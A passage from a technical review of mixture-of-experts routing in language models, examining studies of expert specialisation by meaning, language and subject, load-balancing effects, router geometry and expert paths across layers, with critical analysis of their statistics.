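Here o is the number of experts the two routing decisions share, k is the number each decision chooses, and N is the total number of experts. The expected overlap between two random choices is k²/N. In DeepSeek-R1 this is 64/256 = 0.25, so six shared experts out of eight would give a score of 5.75/7.75, or 0.74.

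In both experiments, all six models reused significantly more of the same experts when the meaning was the same. The difference was largest in the middle layers, but averaged over layers it was at most about 0.06, which in DeepSeek-R1 would be less than half an expert out of eight. An observer could therefore rarely tell from a single routing decision which sense of a word the model was processing.

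Each experiment addresses a weakness in the other. Sentences that use a word in the same sense probably also tend to share a topic, so the first result could partly reflect topic. The second experiment rules this out by keeping the sentence the same, though synonyms may be alike in other ways, such as how common they are.

Olson and colleagues also report that the effect grows with model size. They base this on six models, although one of the smaller ones, Llama 4 Scout, showed a strong effect. The Llama 4 models use one routed expert per layer, so any two routing decisions either match completely or not at all, which makes the results for these models noisy.

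### Languages share experts in the middle layers

Translations let researchers change almost every token while keeping the meaning. Bandarkar and colleagues used FLORES, a set of texts translated into many languages, to compare routing in English with routing in 12 other languages. They studied OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. For each text, they averaged the routing weights over all tokens, then measured how far this average diverged from the average for the English version. They adjusted the divergence to account for routing becoming more concentrated in later layers.

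For languages a model handles well, the divergence was high in the first and last layers and low in between. This suggests that the middle layers mostly process meaning, while the outer layers process the words of a particular language. For Bambara, which the models handle very poorly, the divergence stayed high throughout. It also stayed high throughout for most languages in OLMoE, because that model was trained only on English. For French and Chinese, which OLMoE can partly process, the divergence did fall in the middle layers.

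The models tended to do better at reading comprehension in languages whose middle-layer routing diverged less from English. The correlation between divergence and comprehension ranged from −0.80 to −0.95 in OLMoE's middle layers and from −0.40 to −0.60 in GPT-OSS, with the other two models in between. The models also route related languages similarly, but Bandarkar and colleagues found that this explains only a small part of the correlation.

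Medical and mathematical texts diverged most from general English text in the middle layers, where languages diverge least, though this pattern was weaker than the one for languages. The researchers also listed the experts that ran much more often on non-English text than on English, and those that ran much more often on medical or mathematical text than on general text. With a threshold of 30 percentage points for the difference, no expert was on both lists in any of the four models.

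To test whether the shared experts matter, Bandarkar and colleagues changed the routing. They identified experts in the middle layers that a model uses for mathematics in English, then raised the router's scores for these experts when the model solved problems in other languages. Depending on the model, they either added half a standard deviation to the scores or forced the router to choose the experts. Average accuracy on problems in ten languages changed as follows:

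| Model | Normal routing | Mathematics experts favoured | Change in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4% | 78.0% | −0.4 points |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5% | 58.9% | −2.4 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 71.5% | −0.4 points |

On medical questions in 13 languages, the average gains were between 0.7 and 1.0 points. Bandarkar and colleagues describe these gains as statistically significant, although results got worse in some languages. They also tuned the strength of the intervention and the choice of experts for each model, so the tuning may account for some of this small improvement.

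The pattern of results is more convincing than the size of the gains. Performance on the mathematics problems didn't improve in English, as we would expect if the router already uses these experts well in English. Moving the intervention slightly outside the middle layers made performance significantly worse. These results are some evidence that the routing differences affect what the model can do, and don't merely reflect differences in the text.

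### Neighbouring tokens in one text

If experts specialise by subject, neighbouring tokens should often use the same ones, because a text rarely changes subject from one word to the next. This matters in practice because a device with little memory can keep only some experts in fast memory and must load the others when a token needs them, which slows it down if the routing keeps changing.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Models Suit Expert Offloading*, measured this local routing consistency in 20 models, using 22,528 text samples of 512 tokens each. Their main measure, Segment Routing Best Performance (SRP), tests how well a fixed set of experts could replace the router's choices over a short stretch of text. They choose the best sets in hindsight and compare them with the real routing using the F1 score:

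$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

TP counts the cases where an expert in the fixed set ran, FP those where it didn't, and FN those where an expert outside the set ran. If an expert is in the fixed set for all 16 tokens but runs for only 12, TP is 12 and FP is 4, so its score is 24/28, or 0.86.

Most models had similar scores over 4 tokens, but their scores differed widely over 16. For example, on a piece of Java code in a conference presentation by Liang and colleagues, one layer of GRIN-MoE scored 65 and used a few experts almost continuously, while a layer of Jamba-Mini scored 38 and kept switching between experts.

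The scores don't have the same starting point, however. A fixed set that contains every expert never misses one, and if a fraction p of the experts runs for each token, its F1 score is 2p/(1 + p). A model that runs a quarter of its experts therefore gets at least 40 out of 100, even with random routing. Adding this minimum changes how the results for 16-token segments look:

| Model | Share of experts that run | SRP | Minimum possible |
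|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-MoE-v2 | 1 in 4 | 78 | 40 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 in 16 | 54 | 12 |
| OLMoE | 1 in 8 | 51 | 22 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 in 4 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 3 in 32 | 38 | 17 |
| Switch Transformer (encoder) | 1 in 128 | 19 | 2 |

Mixtral and OLMoE have almost the same score, but Mixtral is 9 points above its minimum and OLMoE is 29 above. Liang and colleagues also report the size of the best fixed set, which shows a similar difference. The set has about 2.5 times as many experts as a token uses in Mixtral's group of models (five of Mixtral's eight), and about 1.25 times as many in OLMoE's group (ten of OLMoE's 64).

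A high score can also just reflect an uneven load. LLaMA-MoE-v2 scores highest because it runs the same group of experts nearly all the time. To study the trade-off between a high score and an even load, Liang and colleagues trained small models that resemble OLMoE. The standard version scored 43.6, compared with 56.4 without load balancing, 36.4 with stronger balancing and 38.8 with two shared experts added.

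Qwen3 and OLMoE have both fairly consistent routing and a reasonably even overall load. Liang and colleagues attribute this to specialisation. An expert for code runs often while the text is code and is idle otherwise, so it can be used heavily within a passage without being overused overall. In both models, experts that favoured particular domains tended to have higher consistency scores, but in most of the models tested, this was not true of experts that favoured particular input tokens. OLMoE's routing was also more consistent on scientific papers and code than on other text, whereas Mixtral's was about equally consistent on all text, which fits with Jiang and colleagues finding no subject specialists in it.

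Despite the standing committee, OLMoE's routing seems to vary more within a sentence or two than its average routing at the end of a test question varies between subjects. Even the best fixed sets of experts for 16 neighbouring tokens score only 51 out of 100, whereas the averages for subjects as different as physics and law share more than 90 per cent of their top experts at the last token of MMLU questions.

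## Whether routing tells us more than the hidden state does

In most mixture-of-experts language models, the router's only input is the token's hidden state, so the routing record can't contain anything that the hidden state doesn't. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick build on this in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, arguing that experts specialise only because different kinds of text produce different hidden states. If so, understanding the specialisation would be at least as hard as understanding hidden states, which is an open problem even for dense models.

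### What a linear router preserves

Because the router is linear, the difference between two tokens' scores is the router matrix P times the difference between their hidden states. If the hidden states are close, the scores must be close too. The paper's Proposition 1 sharpens this by separating the directions in which a model's hidden states mostly lie from the rest. Let Π<sub>r</sub> keep the r most important directions and discard the others. For any two tokens i and j,

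$$\|Ph_i - Ph_j\| \le \|P\,\Pi_r\| \, \|\Pi_r(h_i - h_j)\| + \|P(I - \Pi_r)(h_i - h_j)\|$$

The left side is the distance between the two sets of scores. The first factor on the right measures how strongly the router responds to the main directions, and the second measures how far apart the hidden states are along them. The last term covers the discarded directions and should usually be small.

Wang and colleagues checked this in the middle layers of five models, using 16 web texts. Pairs of tokens with similar hidden states had similar scores, but pairs with very different hidden states sometimes did too.

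Similar routing doesn't imply similar hidden states, because the router's scores don't depend on most of the hidden state. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the router turns 2,048 numbers into 64 scores, so hidden states can differ in at least 1,984 independent directions without changing the scores. The researchers' own results show that similar hidden states aren't necessary for similar expert use, although their abstract calls them "both necessary and sufficient" to explain it.

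Sufficiency is also limited because the bound applies to the scores, and a small change in scores can still reverse the order of two nearly tied experts. In one test, Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,200 most important of 2,048 directions. The top-scoring expert mostly stayed the same, but the expert in sixth place changed for more than 40 per cent of tokens. In some of these cases, the sixth-place expert may only have swapped ranks with another chosen expert.

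The same pattern appeared in comparisons of whole texts, 100 from the web and 100 about mathematics. Texts with similar average hidden states used similar experts, and pairs from different collections tended to have less similar hidden states. This would explain why experts seem to specialise by subject. Wang and colleagues suggest that the standing committee reflects what hidden states have in common across subjects.

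### The direction that all tokens share

Proposition 2 concerns load balancing. It describes each hidden state as a shared part μ plus an individual part ξ<sub>i</sub> that averages out to zero, and it uses a simplified balancing penalty:

$$L = \left\| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{softmax}\big(P(\mu + \xi_i)\big) - \frac{1}{E}\mathbf{1} \right\|^2$$

The penalty is the squared distance between the experts' average weights and an even split. When the scores are small, the softmax is nearly linear, so the individual parts cancel in the average and only Pμ remains. The penalty is near zero only if Pμ is almost the same for every expert. The shared direction then shifts all scores equally, so it doesn't affect which experts run.

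Suppose the shared direction adds 2 to expert 1's score and nothing to the others. Expert 1 then has an advantage on every token. Training can remove this advantage by changing the router so that the shared direction adds the same amount to every score, whether 0 or 2. But the model must also learn to predict text, so Wang and colleagues expect training to remove only part of the advantage.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was reportedly trained with a load-balancing penalty. The hidden states of the tokens in a text become more alike with depth, but after layer 11 the router's outputs do not, because the router responds only weakly to the direction the hidden states share. Trinity-Mini-Base, which balances its load without the penalty, does not show this weakened response.

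The contrast is consistent with the proposition but doesn't prove it. Trinity-Mini's hidden states don't become more alike with depth, so its router has less to suppress. The two models also used different optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates. If Trinity-Mini's balancing works through adjustable biases, a bias of −2 on expert 1 would cancel the advantage in the example without any change to the router matrix.

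Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*. They trained two models of about a billion parameters from the same starting weights, one with the usual balancing penalty (plus a smaller penalty on large scores) and one with biases. In the three layers they examined, the average cosine similarity between the router rows of different experts was 0.57 to 0.63 with the penalty and 0.13 to 0.32 with biases. They conclude that the penalty reduces the differences between experts.

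Cosine similarity alone can't show that, because routing depends only on the differences between rows. For example, the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0. Adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), which have a similarity of 0.96, yet every token still gets the same experts with the same weights. Proposition 2 allows solutions in which all rows share a large component. The two models also ended training with nearly the same perplexity, 15.09 with the penalty and 15.01 with biases.

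### Balancing over small batches

The shared direction depends on which tokens the training balances together. Developers split each training batch into micro-batches that fit on one processor, and a micro-batch often holds just a few texts from one domain. If the texts are all code, the direction their tokens share includes whatever distinguishes code from other text. Balancing within the micro-batch then pushes the router to ignore that distinction.

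The balancing penalty can penalise specialisation when it is calculated over a micro-batch, even if the same routing is balanced over a mixed batch. Suppose a layer has four experts and sends code evenly to experts 1 and 2, and legal text evenly to experts 3 and 4, with full weight. On a micro-batch of code, the penalty is 4 × (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = 2, twice its minimum. Over a batch with equal amounts of code and legal text, it is 1, the minimum.

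Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, tested a fix that adds up the expert counts from all processors before computing the penalty. With micro-batch balancing, no expert had a selection frequency above 0.15 on code or mathematics, but with whole-batch balancing, many exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. The change also improved the models. In one with 3.4 billion parameters, perplexity fell from 8.167 when balancing covered 4 sequences to 8.038 when it covered 512.

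In a control experiment, Qiu and colleagues computed expert frequencies from a random sample of the whole batch, no larger than a micro-batch, and perplexity was 8.041. The variety of the tokens therefore mattered much more than their number. Wang and colleagues suggest that Proposition 2 may explain this result, but they didn't train models to test it.

The timing of the switch to broad balancing also mattered. In a longer run, perplexity was 7.383 with narrow balancing throughout and 7.199 with broad balancing throughout. Switching from narrow to broad after 10 per cent of training gave a perplexity of 7.283, which is only a little over half of the possible gain, and switching halfway through gave a third of it. We would expect this if routing settles early.

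*MoE Routing Testbed* confirms the importance of scope, the number of sequences balanced together, with 98 training configurations on text in eight languages. It measures specialisation by routing purity, the average share of an expert's tokens that come from its most common language. Scope affected the trade-off between purity and even load more than the balancing method did. In a model with 9.6 billion parameters, broader balancing reduced the loss even though the experts were equally busy. The largest improvements were on specialised text such as mathematics.

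Experts may therefore specialise by subject more in some models than in others partly because of how many tokens their load is balanced over during training. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), Qwen3 balances over the whole batch, whereas early models such as OpenMoE balanced within micro-batches. Qiu and colleagues think balancing within micro-batches also explains why Mixtral lacks subject specialists. Wang and colleagues instead point to sparse upcycling, in which experts start as copies of one dense network. Neither team tested its explanation by retraining Mixtral.

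### Different solutions to the same problem

Wang and colleagues give three examples of counterintuitive routing. In one, they used solutions by 60 reasoning models to 30 problems from the February 2025 HMMT, a mathematics competition. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80 per cent of the routing, then compared these sets by Jaccard similarity.

Solutions to the same problem by two different models overlapped by about 60 per cent. This was no higher than the overlap between one model's solutions to different problems, and well below the overlap between one model's repeated attempts at the same problem.

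The 60 models apparently only wrote the solutions. Wang and colleagues then measured how three unnamed mixture-of-experts networks routed these texts. Each comparison is within one network, so the expert numbers are comparable.

The result shows that changing the author affects routing about as much as changing the problem, but not that the problem has no effect. To test this, we would need the overlap between different models' solutions to different problems, but every comparison in the experiment changes only the author or only the problem. If that overlap were 45 per cent, for example, both would matter. All the problems are also competition mathematics, so even different problems have a lot in common.

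The 60 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how large the sets are. If the load were perfectly even, each set would contain 80 per cent of the experts, and two random sets of that size would have a similarity of about 67 per cent. If half the experts handled 80 per cent of the routing, two random sets would have a similarity of about 33 per cent.

### From the prompt to the answer

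Wang and colleagues gave pairs of related requests to Ling-mini, a model trained to follow instructions. Some pairs asked about different concepts in the same style, some asked for the same concept in plain and in mathematical language, and others asked for solutions to competition problems in different languages. Expert use was nearly identical within each pair while the model processed the prompts, but during the answers it stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others. They conclude that routing on the prompt does not reliably predict routing on the answer.

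A much larger test, in *ELDR* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2026), found a substantial correlation between the experts used on a prompt and those used on its answer. It covered Qwen3-30B-A3B, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, using 1,000 requests per model from benchmark questions and another 1,000 from real multilingual conversations. The correlation averaged 0.69, compared with 0.18 for prompts paired with answers to other requests.

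These findings are compatible. A correlation of 0.69 accounts for about half of the variance in expert use, so answers can still diverge after similar prompts. The prompts given to Ling-mini were also deliberately similar. Adding a few words to request an answer in French hardly changes the prompt's average routing, but it changes every token of the answer.

Choi and colleagues used the correlation to send requests with similar prompt routing to the same machine, which then loads fewer experts at each step. This reduced the median time per output token by 5.4 to 14.5 per cent on average, depending on the model and workload. It also worked better than grouping requests by their true subject or language, so prompt routing carries information about later expert use that these labels do not contain.

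The benefit of predicting experts in advance depends on the system. *MELINOE* (2026) reports that it is often marginal on devices with little memory because routing is noisy, and uses fine-tuning to make routing more consistent for each prompt.

### Unrelated texts in the deepest layers

In the remaining example, the later layers of gpt-oss-20b routed a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon to nearly the same experts. The routing diverged when the model began to answer the question.

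Wang and colleagues kept only 12 of the 32 experts in the last layers, choosing the ones used most on a single handwritten paragraph. Doing this in the last two layers raised the loss on prompts about four different topics by less than 10 per cent, but the loss rose substantially when the text also included answers. An audit based only on prompts would therefore have missed experts that the model needs for its answers.

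Wang and colleagues think this happens because gpt-oss starts all its answers in much the same way, and its last layers already prepare for that opening. In support, they found no comparable effect in ERNIE-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, and a weaker one in gpt-oss when they removed the markers that format a conversation. But their explanation fits the last token of a prompt better than the hundreds of earlier tokens, which the expert counts also include. Fine-tuning often computes the loss only on the answers, so it may not have discouraged the last layers from treating all prompt tokens alike.

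### What a coarse summary can still tell us

Routing could be easier to understand than the hidden state, even though the router is a linear map applied to that state. Language models also compute next-token scores by applying a linear map to a hidden state, and anyone can read the highest-scoring token. Explaining why a router groups certain tokens together may require understanding hidden states, but people can describe and use the groups without that explanation.

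Ahrac and colleagues provide evidence that routers roughly group hidden states by similarity. They replaced the learned router with one that keeps a running average of the hidden states each expert has received and sends each token to the experts whose averages are most similar to its hidden state. Perplexity rose by only 2.6 per cent. An expert's number then identifies a cluster of hidden states, which is much less specific than the hidden state itself.

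In OLMoE, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, experts with higher router scores for a token also responded to it more strongly. This is plausible because, during training, a token changes both an expert's router row and its input weights along the direction of the token's hidden state.

Wang and colleagues themselves report a useful signal in the routing. Router confidence, the highest softmax weight averaged over tokens, fell when they shuffled or reversed the tokens of 16 web texts. Scrambled text produces hidden states that align less with the directions the router responds to, so the router's scores become more even.

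A fall in router confidence could warn of unusual input, but scrambled text is an easy case, and fluent text on an unfamiliar subject would be a harder test. Bandarkar and colleagues found that router confidence rises with depth, and faster for languages other than English, so a warning system would have to compare confidence within the same layer and language. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes standard routers as overconfident and reports that routers with a built-in estimate of uncertainty detect unfamiliar input better.

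Routing is also informative enough to be a privacy risk. Wang and colleagues note that expert use can leak information about what a user asked. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a transformer to reconstruct text from expert selections alone, and it recovered 91.2 per cent of the tokens in 32-token passages.

However, a person can't necessarily read information that a trained network can decode. Someone inspecting a model usually has the text already and wants to know what the model did with it, but recovering the words from the routes doesn't show that.

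### Tracing a decision to earlier components

The linearity of the router also has an advantage, because it lets us split a score into parts. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, use the fact that each block adds its outputs to the hidden state. The score of expert e in layer ℓ is therefore a sum:

$$g_e = \frac{1}{\rho}\left( p_e \cdot x_0 + \sum_{c \le \ell} p_e \cdot a_c + \sum_{c < \ell} p_e \cdot m_c \right)$$

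Here x<sub>0</sub> is the token's vector as it enters the network, a<sub>c</sub> and m<sub>c</sub> are the outputs of the attention and expert layers in block c, and p<sub>e</sub> is the router's row for expert e, including a fixed scaling. The model divides the hidden state by its overall size ρ before routing, and Li and colleagues apply the same ρ to every part.

A component's influence on routing is measured by how much its contribution varies between experts. If attention adds 5 to the scores of all three experts in a layer, it does not affect which experts are chosen. If an earlier expert adds 1, 0 and −1 to those scores, it can change the ranking even though its numbers are smaller.

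Li and colleagues applied this to OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral, using the first 32 tokens of web texts. The token's identity mattered most in the first layers, and its influence then fell quickly. After the first few layers, the outputs of earlier experts usually influenced routing more than attention did. Experts therefore help determine where the tokens they process go next.

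A few experts had an especially strong effect on routing many layers later. In OLMoE, these included expert 9 in layer 1 and expert 14 in layer 4, counting from zero. Removing expert 9's contribution to the scores in layers 5, 10 and 15 changed the ranking of the chosen experts far more than removing the contribution of any other expert in layer 1. Setting expert 9's output to zero also removed most of layer 4's unusual influence. Li and colleagues conclude that expert 9 activates expert 14 and that the two shape later routing together.

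The influence measure is only a rough guide to such effects. Two components can make large contributions that cancel out, and a component can also act indirectly by changing what later layers compute. For the experts in layer 1, the rank correlation between measured influence and the actual change in later rankings was 0.58 to 0.71.

Tracing a decision to expert 9 also doesn't explain what that expert represents. Its influence followed much the same pattern on mathematical reasoning as on web text, so the pattern probably has little to do with the subject of the text.

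## Sequences of experts across layers

Most studies of routing look at one layer at a time, but a token in a language model passes through dozens of routers. Several of their choices together can narrow down the kind of token more than any single choice can. Suppose expert 5 in one layer processes medical terms and punctuation, and expert 2 in the next layer processes punctuation and French verbs. A token that goes through both is probably a punctuation mark.

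Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that mixture-of-experts language models generally have polysemantic experts, which each respond to several unrelated concepts, and monosemantic expert paths, which are each specific to one recognisable concept. They conclude that people who want to understand these models should study paths instead of experts.

Each extra layer splits the tokens into smaller groups, and with enough layers each token ends up alone. A path taken by only one token is trivially monosemantic. The claim that paths are monosemantic is therefore interesting only if many tokens share paths and the tokens on a shared path have something in common.

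### What a router can read

Any part of the hidden state that is perpendicular to all the rows of the router matrix P adds exactly zero to every score. Ye and colleagues use this fact to split the hidden state in two. They apply the singular value decomposition, P = UΣV<sup>⊤</sup>, and keep the columns of V that belong to non-zero singular values. These columns span the router's row space, which contains every vector that we can make by adding up multiples of the rows. Projecting h onto this space gives the visible part, and the remainder is the blind part:

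$$h_{\text{vis}} = V V^{\top} h, \qquad h_{\text{blind}} = h - h_{\text{vis}}, \qquad P\,h_{\text{blind}} = 0$$

For example, take a router with two experts whose rows are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and a hidden state of (3, 1, 5). The scores are 3 and 4, the visible part is (3, 1, 0) and the blind part is (0, 0, 5). Changing the 5 to 500 would leave both scores the same.

The visible part can't have more independent directions than the layer has experts. The limit is 64 of 2,048 in OLMoE and 32 of 2,880 in gpt-oss-20b. The blind part doesn't affect which experts the router chooses, but those experts still process it, so it affects the layer's output.

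Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, remove one more direction. They first subtract the average row of the matrix from each row, because adding the same amount to every score changes neither the chosen experts nor their softmax weights. For example, if the rows are (4, 3) and (3, 4), the split of Ye and colleagues counts the whole two-dimensional hidden state as visible. But adding (1, 1) to that hidden state raises both scores by 7 and does not affect the routing. After the subtraction, only the direction (1, −1) counts as visible. The correction could matter in practice because router rows often have a large component in common.

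Ye and colleagues also found that routers rely heavily on a few entries of the hidden state that are large for most tokens. In OLMoE, a simple classifier that received only the 2 per cent of entries with the largest average size, about 40 numbers, identified the top-scoring expert for about half of the tokens. With a random 2 per cent, it did so for only 2 or 3 per cent of tokens. They infer that one routing decision is too coarse to make fine distinctions, and that the model has to make them by combining layers.

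### Predicting the next layer's expert

To find out what each part contains, Ye and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to predict something from a hidden state. These probes had to name a token's top-scoring expert, either in the current layer or in the next one. Across six models and about 2 million tokens of web text, the approximate accuracies were:

| Input to the probe | Expert in the current layer | Expert in the next layer |
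|---|---|---|
| Visible part | 99% | 35% |
| Blind part | 67% | 65–75% |

The 99 per cent follows from the definition, because the visible part determines the scores. The 67 per cent is more surprising, since the blind part can't influence that choice. The blind part must be correlated with the visible part, and a probe can exploit that correlation whether or not the router uses it.

Ye and colleagues call the visible part control and the blind part content. To explain the right-hand column, they suggest that each layer's experts turn content into the control signal for the next router. They write that what drives routing at one layer "becomes irrelevant at the next".

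That claim is too strong, because guessing among 32 to 128 evenly loaded experts would be right 1 to 3 per cent of the time, so 35 per cent accuracy reflects a lot of information. The comparison also favours the blind part, which in gpt-oss-20b gives the probe 2,848 independent numbers, compared with 32 from the visible part.

Their comparison of neighbouring layers has a similar problem. The blind parts had a cosine similarity of 0.75 to 0.90, while the visible parts were much less alike, which Ye and colleagues describe as a control signal that rotates from layer to layer. But the low similarity may show only that neighbouring routers read different directions, which makes the visible parts differ even when the hidden state doesn't change. If two OLMoE routers read unrelated sets of 64 directions, the two visible parts of a single, typical hidden state would have a similarity of about 64/2,048,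 or 0.03, and the two blind parts about 0.97.

Labzin and colleagues tested whether the visible parts have more in common than this suggests. They studied four models, including a version of OLMoE, on encyclopedia text. They first rotated each layer's visible coordinates so that the same tokens were in roughly the same places in every layer. Then they fitted one linear rule, shared across all layers, to predict a token's visible state from its state one layer earlier.

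Much of the apparent change from layer to layer was a change of coordinates. Including the rotations raised the share of variance in the next state that the rule explained from 3 to 22 per cent to 39 to 71 per cent. This was 79 to 90 per cent of what a separate rule for each pair of layers could explain.

They also compared the visible part with the same number of main directions of the whole hidden state, meaning those along which it varies most. These directions were easier to predict one layer ahead, with 79 to 86 per cent of the variance explained, compared with 37 to 54 per cent for the visible part. This fits the view of Ye and colleagues that the rest of the hidden state is steadier. But each set of directions had to predict its own next state, not the next expert, so the test doesn't settle which part better predicts the next routing decision when both have the same number of dimensions.

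An intervention gives clearer evidence that routing information carries over. In layers 9 to 13 of IBM's Granite model, Labzin and colleagues replaced the states that the routers read with states predicted by their single rule. The loss rose by only 0.007, compared with 0.014 when they carried the earlier state forward unchanged and 0.112 when they used the rule without the rotations. Errors added up over longer stretches, and the loss rose by 0.25 over eight layers of a small Phi model. The routers aren't interchangeable, since averaging or sharing their weights after training badly damaged the models.

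### How much of a path is the word itself

If paths group tokens by meaning, they shouldn't simply reflect which word each token is. Ye and colleagues probed both parts of the hidden state for language, token identity and position in the text. They found all three mostly in the blind part, especially in the middle layers, and concluded that routing in those layers bypasses such surface features. The blind part is much larger, though, which could again explain some of the difference.

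Other experiments found that routing carries a good deal of information about word identity. One used gpt-oss-20b, the model in Ye and colleagues' main test of paths. Nuriyev and Kulp gave a small decoder network the experts chosen for one token in all 24 layers, with no information about neighbouring tokens. It identified the exact token 63.1 per cent of the time, from a vocabulary of 201,088. This doesn't directly contradict the probes, because the decoder received all four chosen experts per layer, and much of the information may come from the first and last layers, where Ye and colleagues also find more information about token identity. Nuriyev and Kulp didn't test the middle layers alone.

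Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, measured how the influence of the word changes with depth. They had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which runs 8 of 256 routed experts per layer, write C functions that sort an array. They lined up the 851 finished programs token by token and compared the expert sets at matching positions. These are the results for programs that compile to different machine code, converted from Jaccard similarity into the approximate number of shared experts:

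| Layer | Same token | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 of 8 | 1.5 of 8 |
| 14 | 5.2 of 8 | 2.9 of 8 |

Two random sets of experts would share 0.25 experts on average. In the middle layers, the token therefore matters less and its context more, as Ye and colleagues claim. But even at layer 14, two occurrences of the same token share nearly twice as many experts as two different tokens do. Some of that difference may come from the surrounding code, which is probably more similar where the tokens match.

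An earlier study of whole paths has the same ambiguity. Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, ran 5,000 English sentences through six models and trained a small network to predict each token's part of speech from its expert path. The network was right for 72 per cent of tokens in OLMoE and up to 88 per cent in Phi-3.5-MoE. But always picking a word's most common part of speech was right 91 per cent of the time.

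The same words appear in the training and test data, so the network could have succeeded by recognising words from their paths. A fairer test would put all occurrences of a word in either the training data or the test data, or use only words such as "run" that can be a noun or a verb.

The accuracies may also understate how much information the paths contain. Antoine and colleagues describe the network's input as a list of expert numbers. If the network received these as plain quantities, it would have treated expert 7 as close to expert 8, although the numbering is arbitrary. This would lower accuracy more in models with many experts, and the three models with 60 or 64 experts per layer did have the lowest accuracies.

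### The colon and the bank

Comparing uses of the same token controls for word identity. Ye and colleagues plotted the paths of 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Some colons introduced a type in program code, as in "a: int", some introduced a list or explanation, and some separated hours from minutes. In the plot, the paths form a separate bundle for each of these three roles.

Such paths would look tangled if plotted with the original expert numbers, so Ye and colleagues reordered the experts in each layer to reduce the number of crossing lines. They computed the order from all the colons together and used it for all three roles, so the differences between the bundles aren't caused by the layout.

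However, the evidence is visual, with no measurement of how often a colon's path reveals its role or how much the paths of two colons with the same role differ. The roles also coincide with different kinds of text. A colon before a type always appears in program code and a colon in a time always appears between digits, so a router that responded only to neighbouring tokens would also produce three bundles. A harder test would use colons from a single language such as Python, where a colon can introduce a type, separate a dictionary key from its value or open an indented block.

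*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a similar example with the word "bank". The sets of experts used for "bank" after "muddy river" and after "the central" had a Jaccard similarity of 14 per cent in the first two layers examined and 33 per cent in the third. If each set has four members, the two sets shared one expert in each of the first two layers and two in the third. The paper concludes that routing is "genuinely semantic", but this example is a single pair of phrases. Testing the conclusion would require a comparison with two different phrases about rivers, which might also share few experts.

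Olson and colleagues compared a thousand sentence pairs and found that a change of meaning altered the expert set at a single layer only slightly. Slight changes in each of 48 layers could still add up to a recognisable difference between paths. That would be the best argument for studying paths, and a test would be to measure how accurately a classifier separates the two meanings as it is given data from more layers.

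### Tokens on the same path in gpt-oss-20b

In their main test, Ye and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b on about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish web text and recorded the top-scoring expert for each token in each of layers 8 to 16. They then grouped the tokens that had the same sequence of nine experts.

One group that Ye and colleagues show contains the English word "overseas" and the Chinese words 海外 and 境外, which mean nearly the same thing. Another contains "cholesterol", "sugar", the Chinese word for blood lipids and the Spanish word for fat. A third contains the brand names Adidas, Lenovo (in Chinese) and McDonald's. They write that thousands of other groups are similarly coherent.

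The paper doesn't report what share of the tokens follow the same path as another token. Nine layers with 32 experts each allow 32<sup>9</sup>, or about 35 trillion, different paths, so even in a sample of 10 million, a token could easily be alone on its path. If there were 5,000 coherent groups of 20 tokens each, for example, they would cover 1 per cent of the sample.

To see whether the visible part produces this structure, Ye and colleagues ran a second test that replaces experts with clusters. In each of the nine layers they used k-means to sort the tokens into 32 clusters, once by the visible part, once by the blind part and once by the whole hidden state. They then grouped the tokens that fell into the same cluster in all nine layers. From each of the three versions they drew 100 groups, had an automated scorer discard the uninterpretable ones, and counted the distinct tokens among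 ten samples from each remaining group:

| Clusters based on | Groups that passed the screen | Distinct tokens in ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Visible part | at least 95% | 4.3 |
| Blind part | at least 95% | 1.1 |
| Whole hidden state | at least 95% | 1.4 |

Groups based on the blind part mostly contain one token repeated ten times, while those based on the visible part contain different words, so the two parts evidently organise tokens differently. But nearly all groups of every kind passed the screen, so it did not distinguish between them. Ye and colleagues also don't report how single experts, or clusters from a single layer, would do on the same screen. Without that comparison, the test doesn't show that paths are easier to interpret than experts.

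The larger variety of words may also arise simply because the visible part is small. In this model it has 32 numbers, while the whole hidden state has 2,880. A summary that short has to discard most details, possibly including the exact word. The natural control would be a random projection of the hidden state onto 32 directions. If its groups also contained about four distinct tokens and passed the screen just as often, the router's directions would not be special.

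Ye and colleagues also haven't tested whether a path affects the model's behaviour in the way its label implies. They suggest steering a token onto another path by changing the visible part and leaving its content unchanged, but say it is an open question whether the two would stay separate in the model's later behaviour.

### Sharing one router among several layers

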